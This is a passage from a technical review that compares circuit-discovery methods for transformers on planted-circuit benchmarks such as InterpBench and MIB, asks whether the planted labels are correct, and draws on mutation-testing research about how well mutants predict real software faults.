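Tan and colleagues developed GCL on 25 networks and tested it on 16 others. The version they selected had a median AUROC of 0.946 on the test networks. They also trained a control without message passing, so its nodes could not exchange information, and its median was 0.926. Across training runs with different random seeds, each median had a standard deviation of about 0.014, so the gap of 0.020 isn't large. Other versions of GCL give some support for message passing. Among eight matched pairs that used this kind of graph, the version with message passing had the higher median in six and the lower in one, and the remaining pair tied.

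The choice of configuration involved some luck. Tan and colleagues tried 46 configurations and chose between them by cross-validation on the 25 development networks. One configuration they didn't choose reached 0.962 on the test networks. Another scored 0.931 in cross-validation, close to the chosen configuration's 0.942, but only 0.816 on the test networks. Part of the difficulty is that the test networks can be much larger, with up to 1,520 edges compared with at most 262 in the development networks.

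They also adapted PGExplainer, a method for explaining the predictions of graph neural networks. For each transformer, their version trains a small MLP to score the edges using features of the transformer's weights. The scores determine a random mask, and the MLP is trained so that the masked transformer gives the same output as the unmasked one. The method is therefore closer to subnetwork probing than to GCL. It needs known circuits only for choosing its settings. Its median AUROC was 0.950.

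Tan and colleagues reran the five methods from InterpBench on the same 16 test networks. EAP-IG had the highest median score, followed by PGExplainer and GCL. This ranking is based on curves drawn at ten fixed circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The median test network has 262 edges, so the three smallest sizes allow at most one edge in it. When they drew the curves from every available cut-off instead, ACDC ranked first with a median of 0.979 and PGExplainer fell to 0.887.

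### Recall and false discoveries

Tan and colleagues also report precision and recall, which show what the AUROCs mean in practice. The table gives their precision figures converted to FDR. In the middle columns, each method could select at most as many edges as the planted circuit contains. In the last two, it could select 5% of the network's edges. All figures are medians over the 16 test networks.

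| Method | AUROC, all cut-offs | Recall, planted size | FDR, planted size | Recall, 5% of edges | FDR, 5% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| GCL | 0.945 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
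| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.848 | 0.36 | 0.50 | – | – |

The node version of subnetwork probing has no figures in the last columns because its 5% refers to nodes. GCL's AUROC comes from a different configuration than its other figures because cross-validation selected a different one when the curves used every cut-off.

At the planted size, ACDC has by far the lowest FDR, but its recall is about the same as that of EAP and EAP-IG. A method that returned exactly the allowed number of edges would have equal recall and precision on each network, so ACDC's higher precision means it often returned fewer edges than allowed.

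The median planted circuit contains 5.7% of the edges, but the 5% limit still allows more edges than the planted circuit has. This is because Tan and colleagues apply the limit before they merge each head's query, key and value inputs, which changes the proportions. Recall divided by precision equals the number of returned edges divided by the number of true ones. For EAP-IG this ratio is 0.929/0.477, so it returned about twice as many edges as the planted circuit has. The extra edges raised its recall from 0.58 to 0.93 and its FDR only from 0.42 to 0.52. At 10% of the edges, its median recall was 1, but 71% of the edges it returned were false.

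EAP-IG with a generous limit suits someone who wants a list containing nearly the whole circuit and can check the extra edges by hand. ACDC with a strict limit is better for someone who needs to trust each edge, though nearly three in ten of the edges it returns would typically still be wrong.

The good result for plain EAP conflicts with the first InterpBench comparison, in which it was clearly the worst method. The test networks overlap only partly with the original 16. Tan and colleagues also used their development networks to decide whether to rank each method's edges by raw score or by absolute value. This choice matters for EAP because its scores can be negative. In the two-edge example, EAP-IG gave both important edges negative scores, so ranking by raw score would put them last. Nobody has tested which of these differences explains the change. EAP also remains less consistent than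 the other two leading methods. Its mean AUROC over all cut-offs was 0.896, compared with 0.956 for ACDC and 0.949 for EAP-IG. EAP's median was much higher than its mean, at 0.960, so it must have done badly on some networks.

### Do the same methods win on language models?

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that includes both planted and natural networks. It covers IOI, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, with four pretrained models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and scores circuits in those models by faithfulness. For IOI, Mueller and colleagues also trained one network with a planted circuit, in the style of InterpBench, and scored circuits found in it by AUROC.

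Their faithfulness measure covers many circuit sizes at once. Let $m$ be the logit difference, $\mathcal N$ the full network and $\varnothing$ the network with everything ablated. The faithfulness of circuit $C$ is the share of the difference between these two that the circuit recovers:

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal N)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

If $C_k$ is the circuit a method returns when it may keep a fraction $k$ of the edges, the circuit-model distance (CMD) is

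$$\mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1\big|1-f(C_k)\big|\,dk.$$

A CMD of 0 means the circuit behaves like the full network at every size. Mueller and colleagues approximate the integral from ten sizes, and Tan and colleagues later used the same ten.

The table shows the results for IOI, including those of some methods that are new here. Uniform gradient sampling learns a mask over edges. Information flow routes uses no ablation and keeps an edge if the sending node's output is similar to the receiving node's input. "Optimal" ablation replaces an activation with a constant trained to harm the model's performance as little as possible.

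| Method | Planted network, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, resampling | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
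| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Node attribution with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Node attribution | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Excluding the random scores, the ranking of the ten methods on the planted network has a rank correlation of −0.03 with the ranking on GPT-2 small, which means no agreement, and 0.65 with the ranking on Qwen. The rankings on the two language models also agree only partly, with a correlation of 0.47. For these methods, the ranking on the planted network therefore predicted the ranking on Qwen at least as well as the ranking on GPT-2 small did. These correlations are rough because they come from so few methods and a single planted network.

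Exact patching strongly affects the result for GPT-2 because it is the best method there and the worst on the planted network. Without it, the correlation rises from −0.03 to 0.35. Exact patching doesn't always beat approximations, even though it replaces each edge separately and measures the true effect. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. It was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many edges change together. Neither reason fully accounts for its AUROC of 0.28 on the planted network, since a random ranking would score about 0.5. A score this low suggests the ranking was partly reversed, which could happen if important edges had negative scores.

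The choice of ablation also affects the comparison. On both language models, EAP had a lower CMD with resampling than with mean or optimal ablation, and on GPT-2 the difference was tenfold. Mueller and colleagues expected this because they also used resampling to calculate CMD. On the planted network, where the score is agreement with known edges, resampling was slightly worse than the other two. A gap of 0.04 or 0.05 on one network could be noise, but there is no sign of the large advantage resampling had under CMD. Some of that advantage may therefore come from using the same ablation for the search and the test rather than from finding better edges.

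Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with interpolated inputs performs best across all their tasks and models. On their planted network, however, six other methods matched or beat it. They did not test ACDC.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues) describes a community competition that extended MIB so that teams could compare new methods under the same conditions. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) entered combinations of existing methods. They either merged the scores that several methods gave each edge or ran the methods one after another. Merging should help most when the methods make different mistakes. A planted circuit would be a good test of this because it shows which edges each method got wrong.

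Tan and colleagues describe MechRL, a 2026 method by Barsat Khadka that trains an agent to find circuits without using known circuits. Like GCL, it can then work on new behaviours without further training. Its rewards are based on the effects of interventions rather than agreement with a planted answer, so a planted circuit would be an independent test of it.

### Faithfulness on the planted networks themselves

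The comparison in MIB changes both the network and the measure. Tan and colleagues separated the two by calculating CMD on their 16 planted test networks. They also calculated average precision, which summarizes precision across recall levels.

| Method | Average precision (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.615 | 0.054 |
| ACDC | 0.581 | 0.043 |
| PGExplainer | 0.553 | 0.105 |
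| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.509 | 0.047 |
| GCL | 0.489 | 0.179 |
| EAP | 0.487 | 0.168 |
| GCL without message passing | 0.379 | 0.190 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.352 | 0.138 |

The rankings by CMD and by average precision agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71. ACDC and EAP-IG are in the top three on both. Where the rankings differ, a method usually ranks higher on the metric closer to what it optimizes. Subnetwork probing searches for masks that preserve the output, and both of its versions rank higher on CMD than on average precision. GCL is trained to recognize planted edges and ranks higher on average precision.

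EAP's results are harder to explain that way. At the planted size, it had the highest median recall of any method, yet its CMD was about four times ACDC's. One likely reason is that recall rises with each correct edge, while a circuit that lacks one essential edge may not work at all. Even when EAP could keep 10% of the edges, its median recall was only 0.85, and a network might not recover its behaviour until the last few missing edges are included.

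CMD also gives little weight to small circuits, because it averages evenly over all circuit sizes. The sizes near a typical planted circuit, up to about 6% of the edges, make up only 6% of the range. Sizes above 20% of the edges make up 80% of it, and by 20%, ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and both versions of subnetwork probing had a median recall of 1. A method could therefore rank the most important edges poorly with little effect on its CMD, provided its somewhat larger circuits included all of them.

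## Is the planted circuit the one the network really uses?

Recall and the false-discovery rate (FDR) compare the edges a method returns with a list of labelled edges, and that list can be wrong. Suppose a planted circuit has 20 labelled edges, but the trained network doesn't use two of them and uses three unlabelled edges. A perfect method would return the 21 edges the network uses. Its recall would be 18/20, or 0.90, and its FDR would be 3/21, or 0.14, even though it made no mistakes.

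### How a label can be wrong

| What happens in the network | What it does to a perfect method's score |
|---|---|
| A component outside the circuit adds a constant | Raises the FDR under zero ablation |
| A component outside the circuit is constant on the training inputs but varies on others | Raises the FDR on those other inputs |
| Components hide one another's effects | Raises the FDR if the builders' check missed them |
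| A labelled edge carries nothing the task needs | Lowers recall |

Whether a constant makes the label wrong depends on what counts as using a component. A network that computes $3x+2$ needs the 2 to get the right answer, but the 2 carries no information about the input, so the strictness loss does not penalize it.

That loss also covers only the inputs and interventions that occur in training. The builders of the first 16 InterpBench networks resampled one spare component at a time during training, but by the end of a search ACDC has replaced the activations on most of the network's edges at once. Changing the prompts can also matter. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task in pretrained language models, and circuits found on one variant often failed on the other.

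Components can also hide one another's effects. A joint check can miss effects that cancel out, and a single-node check can miss components that back each other up. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports backup in GPT-2. Removing any one of three particular edges left the model's accuracy on indirect object identification (IOI) at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%.

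In InterpBench's identity network, one node labelled as part of the circuit has no effect, so the network seems not to use it. The published node effects are consistent with a labelled circuit of only two nodes, so a method that correctly left this node out would miss half the labelled nodes. Some labelled edges may also be unused, because InterpBench's check ablated whole nodes, and a node the network uses can still have a connection it doesn't use.

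### What ablation reveals in InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues found that nodes outside the circuit had almost no effect under resample or mean ablation. Under zero ablation, however, eight of the 16 main networks had at least one outside node whose ablation changed some answers. The table shows five of them.

| Task | Effects of circuit nodes | Effects of outside nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Opening minus closing brackets | 0.82 to 0.98 | 0 to 1.00 |
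| `frac_prevs` | 0.72 to 0.97 | 0 to 0.43 |
| Counting words by length | 0.78 to 0.79 | 0 to 0.11 |
| Extracting unique tokens | 0 to 0.82 | 0 to 0.11 |
| Detecting spam | 0 | 0 to 0.10 |

The bracket network is the extreme case. Zeroing the median outside node changed 75% of its answers.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the planted circuits may not fully match the ones the networks use, or that the result may come from zero ablation, which is widely considered unreliable. The spam detector supports the second explanation. Zeroing its circuit nodes never changed the answer, but resampling them always did, so zero ablation missed nodes that were clearly essential.

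Constant outputs could explain much of the rest, because most of the outside nodes with large effects had small outputs that varied little. One exception is an attention head in `frac_prevs` that had an effect of 0.42. The size of its output averaged 1.51, with a standard deviation of 0.55. That output could still be constant in the relevant sense if it differs between positions but not between prompts. Gupta and colleagues also single out an MLP in the word-counting network whose role they don't understand.

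Another of their tests gives more reason to doubt the labels. They mean-ablated all the nodes outside the planted circuit at once, which is the usual test of whether a circuit is faithful. Accuracy stayed at 100% in two networks but fell below 90% in nine. It was 63% for the identity task and zero for `frac_prevs`.

Gupta and colleagues point out that ablating many nodes together can push a network into states it never normally reaches, and that numerical tasks are sensitive to small changes. For `frac_prevs`, accuracy rose from zero at a tolerance of 0.05 to 84% at 0.25 and 99% at 0.5. But the answers are fractions between 0 and 1, so a network that always answered 0.5 would also pass at a tolerance of 0.5.

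The explanation based on unusual states isn't fully convincing either. Mean ablation has no effect on components with constant outputs, however many are ablated, because each output already equals its mean. The drop in accuracy therefore suggests that some outside components vary, at least between positions. Small contributions may also add up. Ten components that each shift the answer by 0.04 would all pass a check with a tolerance of 0.05, but together they could shift it by 0.4. If a discovery method returned some of these components, the benchmark would count them as false discoveries even though their effect is real.

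The 69 networks added later should do better on this test, because their training resampled random sets of outside components together.

### Eight networks out of thirty

Tan and colleagues tried to plant 30 TracrBench programs, but only eight gave usable networks. One program didn't compile within their time limit, and the networks for the other 21 didn't reproduce their programs' behaviour.

Discarding the failures was reasonable, since a network that gives wrong answers isn't running the planted program. But most of the remaining circuits are small. Five of the eight belong to a group in which every circuit has one to three edges, while the median circuit in the test set has 18. Comparing these eight with the 21 failures would show whether larger circuits failed more often.

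Such selection could raise a method's score without any change to the method. Suppose ten of the 30 programs have simple circuits, on which a method's recall is 0.9, and the other 20 have complex ones, on which it is 0.5. Average recall over all 30 is 0.63. If the selection keeps seven simple circuits and one complex one, the average rises to 0.85. The selection had little direct influence on the test scores that Tan and colleagues report, because they used seven of the eight networks for development and only one is in their test set.

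The check also compared only outputs, so a network could pass it by computing the right answer outside the planted circuit, as the networks trained without the strictness loss did. Requiring every network to pass joint ablation tests as well would make the labels more reliable, but it would probably remove even more of the difficult circuits.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

The labels also presuppose a single right answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. For each subgraph connecting the inputs to the output, they deleted the rest of the network and checked whether the subgraph still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits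 that did so perfectly.

Méloux and colleagues also tried to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that responded to interchange interventions as the algorithms' variables should. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

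The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median count from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

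These counts overstate the number of rival mechanisms. The search didn't require circuits to be minimal, so a working circuit with one harmless edge added counts as another circuit. But choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

Chen and colleagues found alternative circuits in GPT-2 by searching for sets of edges that solve a task, with a penalty for overlapping with a set found earlier. For IOI, they found sets of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that shared only 96. With either set kept and all other edges set to zero, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. If the first set were the ground truth, a method that returned the second would have a recall of 0.08 and an FDR of 0.93. Chen and colleagues criticize Tracr and InterpBench for scoring discovery methods as if only one circuit could be correct.

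They argue that both sets are active when the model runs normally. Success in isolation is weak evidence for that, because a search that can switch about 32,000 edges on or off may find a subnetwork that solves the task in a way the intact model doesn't. But some redundancy in language models seems to be active in normal use. Makou and colleagues cite work on Llama-2 7B in which several pathways write the answer at the same time.

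The number of alternatives may also depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models and found alternatives more often when the model's confidence in its answer was low. If the same holds for planted networks, they may have relatively few alternatives, because their builders train them to near-perfect accuracy.

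Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. Formal verification can certify that a circuit found in a small network matches the network's behaviour, but it might certify a different circuit as well. They therefore regard circuits known by construction as the clearest source of labels.

Planting a circuit reduces the number of alternatives. In most of the main InterpBench networks, resampling any one circuit node nearly always changes the answer. If the nodes outside the circuit have no effect, even in combination, then a circuit that left out exactly one planted node would fail. An alternative would have to leave out at least two planted nodes whose effects cancelled. However, the joint ablation results cast doubt on the assumption that the outside nodes have no effect. Circuits defined by edges also have more possible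 alternatives than circuits defined by nodes, because the same information can reach a node by more than one route.

Even if we recorded the result of every possible intervention, we might not be able to tell which circuit is correct, because there are several definitions of a minimal circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example of a three-node circuit that breaks if any one node is removed but still works if a particular pair is removed. The $3x+2$ network from earlier has the same structure, with one node that computes the answer and two others, A and B, that cancel each other out. All three nodes belong to the circuit if "minimal" means that no single node can be removed without breaking it, but A and B are false discoveries if it means the smallest circuit that works.

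### The comparison with equivalent mutants

Mutation testing has a similar problem with equivalent mutants, which lower a test suite's score although no test could detect them. The closest counterpart is a labelled edge that carries no signal, because removing it doesn't change the network's behaviour but missing it lowers recall. An alternative circuit is worse because it also raises the FDR.

No algorithm can detect every equivalent mutant of an arbitrary program. A transformer with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length has finitely many inputs and subgraphs, so the only obstacle is the amount of computation. But the median graph in the test set that Tan and colleagues used has 262 edges, and therefore about $10^{79}$ subgraphs.

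Dead edges are easier to deal with. Builders can ablate each labelled edge on thousands of prompts and flag those whose removal never changes the output. They shouldn't automatically delete the flagged edges from the labels, because an edge with a backup would also seem to do nothing.

### Defining the circuit by interventions

Stating which interventions an explanation must predict can reduce the ambiguity. The node from earlier outputs $\min(a+b,1)$, and both inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Keeping just one input at its clean value preserves the clean output, so circuits with only $a$, only $b$, or both all pass a faithfulness test. Testing all four combinations of clean and corrupted inputs rules out the two single-input circuits.

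| a | b | Network's output | Predicted from a alone | Predicted from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that adding interventions can never enlarge the set of explanations that predict the result of every intervention exactly. But more than one explanation may remain. In the XOR network, all 159 matches between algorithms and neurons had already passed every interchange intervention.

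Stricter requirements seem to make the discovered circuits more consistent. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI repeatedly, changing only the order in which it tested attention heads. Of the edges found in at least one run, 29% appeared in every run under resampling, but only 4% did under zero ablation. They also tested Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over edges. The lowest overlap between two of its runs was 0.34 when the circuit had to match the model's full output, and 0.06 when it only had to get the answer right. Loose criteria therefore account for much of the disagreement, but an overlap of 0.34 is still far from a unique circuit.

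This approach works when the methods under test use the same interventions that define the labels. If InterpBench's circuits are defined by resampling on the task's own inputs, components with constant outputs are outside the circuits by definition, and the zero-ablation result isn't a labelling error. But the labels would still be unsuitable for scoring a method that uses zero ablation. The definition also wouldn't explain the failures under joint mean ablation, because components with constant outputs could not have caused them.

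### Accepting more than one circuit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* compares families of circuits instead of single ones. A benchmark could likewise compare a method's circuit with the closest match in a set of equivalent circuits. A method that returned the second of the two IOI circuits would then get the full score.

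This is practical when builders can list the alternatives, as they can in a network as small as the one for XOR, or when they planted the redundancy themselves, for example by training two heads to do the same job.

In GPT-2, Chen and colleagues ran their search for IOI circuits 20 times. Only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, while 7,382, nearly a quarter of the graph, appeared in at least one. A benchmark that accepted any of those 7,382 edges would not be useful, because a method that guessed at random would have a precision of about 0.23. Comparing a method's answer with each complete circuit separately avoids this problem, but the 20 runs probably missed some circuits.

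### Comparing methods on the same labels

If the aim is only to rank methods, some labelling errors may cancel out. Let $\delta$ be the share of labelled edges that carry nothing, $r$ the share of the working labelled edges that a method finds, and $g$ the share of the dead ones that it returns. Its measured recall is $(1-\delta)r+\delta g$, so the measured difference between methods 1 and 2 is

$$(1-\delta)(r_1-r_2)+\delta(g_1-g_2).$$

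If both methods return dead edges equally often, the second term is zero. If 10% of the labeled edges are dead, a true difference of 0.10 is then measured as 0.09, and the ranking stays the same.

The errors don't cancel when they affect one method more than another. A method that uses zero ablation may return components that add constants, while a method that uses resampling leaves them out. Graph Circuit Learning (GCL) is a harder case because it learns from planted labels, so it can learn to return dead edges if they follow a pattern. If GCL returned 90% of the dead edges in the example and ACDC returned none, GCL's recall would rise by 0.09, enough to hide a true disadvantage of 0.10.

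Comparing methods also doesn't correct the absolute figures. When ACDC selected no more edges than the planted circuit contains, its median false discovery rate was 0.29. If the network really uses some of the edges counted as false, the true rate is lower, but ranking ACDC against other methods can't show by how much.

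## Does detecting mutants predict detecting real faults?

Studies of real faults that developers fixed show that mutants are a good guide to where a test suite needs more tests, but are less reliable for ranking testing tools. The share of mutants that a suite detects can also be far from the share of real faults it detects.

Mutants can be suitable for one of these uses but not another. Suppose suite A detects 90% of the mutants in a program and 60% of the real faults, while suite B detects 80% and 50%. The mutant detection rates rank the two suites correctly, but each is 30 percentage points higher than the suite's detection rate for real faults. Developers could still improve suite B by writing tests for the mutants it misses.

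### Detection rates for mutants and other faults

*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared detection rates on eight C programs. Only one, Space, came with real faults. It is a program of about 5,900 lines from the European Space Agency, with 38 faults that people made by accident and later corrected.

Andrews and colleagues drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests each from a pool of 13,585. They ran every suite on the 38 faulty versions of Space and on a tenth of its 11,379 mutants. They left out mutants that no test in the pool detected, treating them as equivalent to the original program. The median suite detected 75% of the mutants and 76% of the real faults.

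This agreement is between averages, and individual suites varied much more. Their detection rates ranged from 65% to 82% for mutants and from 53% to 97% for real faults. The averages could match even if the suites best at detecting mutants were no better than the rest at detecting real faults. According to Just and colleagues, Namin and Kakarla later studied the same program with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between the two rates.

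The other seven programs, the Siemens suite, have between 137 and 513 lines each. Ten people had put faults into them by hand, trying to make them realistic. In all seven programs, the random suites detected mutants more often than the hand-seeded faults, by 6 to 34 points. The last column of the table gives the detection rate for the other faults divided by the rate for mutants, which is the ratio needed for an error-seeding estimate.

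| Program | Mutants detected (mean) | Other faults detected (mean) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space (real faults) | 0.75 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| Printtokens2 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Totinfo | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Tcas | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Replace | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Schedule | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Schedule2 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Printtokens | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

A tester who assumed a ratio of 1 would estimate the number of faults in Space almost correctly but would miss about a third of those in Printtokens.

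Andrews and colleagues conclude that the hand-seeded faults were unusually hard to detect. On average, a single test from the pool detected a Space fault 14% of the time and a Siemens fault only 3.5% of the time. Stronger tests for Space would not explain the difference, because they would also have detected its mutants more often, and Space had the lowest mutant detection rate of the eight programs.

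Much of that difficulty probably comes from how the Siemens suite's creators chose its faults. They discarded about 38% of the original faults because at least 350 tests detected them, and another 18% because they were too hard to detect. Removing the easy faults lowers the detection rate of any test suite. Detection rates therefore depend heavily on which seeded faults the builders keep, so the comparison doesn't show that people are bad at inventing realistic faults.

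The close match on Space also comes from only one program and one set of mutation rules. Faults written by a language model would need the same check, because a fault can look realistic and still be much easier or harder to detect than the faults programmers make.

### How many real faults have a matching mutant?

Just and colleagues studied 357 real faults in five Java programs with 321,000 lines in total. They began with 1,179 code changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. They kept a fault only if they could compile the code, reproduce the fault with a test and separate the fix from unrelated edits. The sample therefore excludes faults that nobody found and faults that no available test exposes.

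They counted a fault as coupled to mutants if the test that exposes it also detected at least one mutant that the rest of the test suite missed. By this measure, 73% of the faults were coupled.

An extra test can detect new mutants just because it runs code that no earlier test ran. The study included 480 fault-exposing tests, since some faults had several. Of the 222 that ran new statements, 94% detected additional mutants, with an average of 28 per test. Of the 258 that ran no new statements, only 59% did, with an average of two. The 59% is the better measure of how closely mutants resemble real faults, because these tests detect the mutants by checking the code more thoroughly. Interpreting it fully also requires knowing how often a new test that exposes no fault detects a new mutant.

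Just and colleagues inspected the other 95 faults by hand to find out what kind of rule could have produced a matching mutant.

| What a matching mutant would need | Faults | Example of the real fault |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger version of an existing rule | 25 | The programmer left out a `return` statement |
| A new rule | 7 | The programmer forgot to escape special characters in a string |
| No suitable rule exists | 63 | The programmer used the wrong algorithm |

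Some of the 25 would be fairly easy to cover. Twelve need a rule that deletes statements such as `return` and `break`, which mutation tools usually leave alone because the result may not compile. The 63 reflect a more basic limitation. In 37 of them, developers had to modify or replace the algorithm, and no small textual change to the correct version would recreate the original mistake.

Even a fault on a single line can have no matching mutant. In this example from a mathematics library, the first line is the faulty code and the second is the fix:

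```
- if (u * v == 0)
+ if ((u == 0) || (v == 0))
```

Both versions are meant to check whether u or v is zero, but the faulty one checks their product. If u and v are 32-bit integers and both equal 65,536, their product is $2^{32}$, which is too large to store and wraps around to 0, so the faulty code treats two non-zero numbers as if one of them were zero. A mutation tool might change == to != or replace an operator, and tests with small numbers would detect those mutants. A suite could therefore detect every mutant of this line without trying numbers large enough to expose the fault.

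A study at Google produced a similar coupling rate. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, examined 1,502 high-priority bugs in C++, Java, Python and Go. For each bug, they looked for mutants in the lines that the fix changed. They counted the bug as coupled if the tests added with the fix detected a mutant that the existing tests had missed. They found that 70% of the bugs were coupled.

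Petrović and colleagues then inspected 50 of the 459 uncoupled bugs. Fourteen needed a stronger rule, 13 needed a new one, and 23 had no suitable rule. If the sample is representative, about 14% of all the bugs at Google had no suitable rule, compared with 18% of the faults in the Java study. These figures are reasonably close, given that the studies used different programs and slightly different definitions. Petrović and colleagues add that mutants can help test whether programmers implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the right one.

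Fewer real faults have a matching mutant when the definition of a match is stricter. In *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, Gay and Salahirad used 144 faults from the same five Java programs and mutated only the lines the fixes had changed. They called a mutant strongly coupled if it made exactly the same tests fail as the real fault, for the same reasons. Only 51% of the faults had such a mutant, ranging from 27% to 60% across the programs.

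About 10% of the 32,002 mutants were strongly coupled, but this figure depends heavily on the choice of mutation rules. One rule, which replaces a value in a return statement with another variable, method call or constant, produced 58% of all the mutants. Other rules apply very rarely, and the one with the best coupling score produced only two mutants, both for the same fault.

Gay and Salahirad suggest keeping only the rules whose median mutant scores at least 4 on their ten-point coupling scale. This would remove 81% of the mutants, and about a quarter of the rest would be strongly coupled. But they chose the rules and measured the benefit on the same faults, so the rules may do less well on new programs.

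Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, measured resemblance on a continuous scale. If $F$ is the set of tests that detect a real fault and $M$ is the set that detect a mutant, their similarity is

$$\frac{|F\cap M|}{\sqrt{|F|\,|M|}}.$$

The similarity between a mutant and a fault equals 1 if exactly the same tests detect both, and 0 if no test detects both. Suppose four tests detect the fault. If those four and five others detect the mutant, the similarity is $4/\sqrt{4\times 9}$, or 0.67. If 100 tests detect the mutant, including all four, the similarity is only 0.2.

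About half the faults had at least one mutant with a similarity of 0.9 or more, but only about 1% of all mutants had a similarity above 0.5 to a given fault. The low share is partly because a program contains mutants in many places, while each comparison involves a single fault. A mutant that looks irrelevant to one fault may closely resemble another fault that nobody has found. Still, a mutation score counts all mutants equally, so the few that resemble a particular fault have little influence on it.

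### The dispute over test-suite size

If mutation scores are useful for comparing suites, a suite that detects a real fault should usually have a higher score than one that misses it. Just and colleagues tested this with 35,141 automatically generated suites. For 194 of the faults, some suites detected the fault and others missed it. They compared the suites in pairs and counted only mutants in code that both suites ran, so a suite could not score higher just by running more code.

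The suite that detected the fault had the higher mutation score with an average probability of 0.66 to 0.81, depending on the program. This probability is an AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, so the mutation score was informative but far from decisive. Just and colleagues also found that, in four of the five programs, the mutation score correlated more strongly with fault detection than statement coverage did.

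Papadakis and colleagues objected that this study did not control for suite size. A larger suite is likely to detect more mutants and more real faults, so the two could rise together even if detecting mutants had nothing to do with detecting real faults. The team pooled developers' tests with generated ones for 231 of the Java faults and 68 faults in four C programs, then drew 10,000 random suites for each fault. Most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75 when the suites varied in size, but the correlations fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 when all the suites were the same size.

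Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) replied in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that this drop is misleading. Half of them had worked on the 2014 study, but their argument rests on mathematics that readers can check.

Part of it concerns the correlation coefficient itself. A suite either detects a particular fault or misses it, while mutation scores vary continuously, so the points cannot all lie on a straight line and the correlation cannot reach 1. If the scores follow a normal distribution and a share $p$ of the suites detect the fault, the highest possible correlation is

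$$r_{\max}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi p(1-p)}}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{z^2}{2}\Big),$$

where $z$ is the point on the standard normal curve with a share $p$ of the area below it. The maximum is about 0.80 when half the suites detect the fault, and falls to 0.58 when 90% or 10% do.

Fixing the size of the suites often pushes $p$ close to 0 or 1. If a pool has $N$ tests and $K$ of them detect the fault, a random suite of $n$ tests detects it with probability

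$$p=1-\binom{N-K}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

Chen and colleagues give the example of a fault in the Closure compiler that 23 of 6,068 tests detect. The table lists the correlations they observed and the maximum their formulas give for each suite size.

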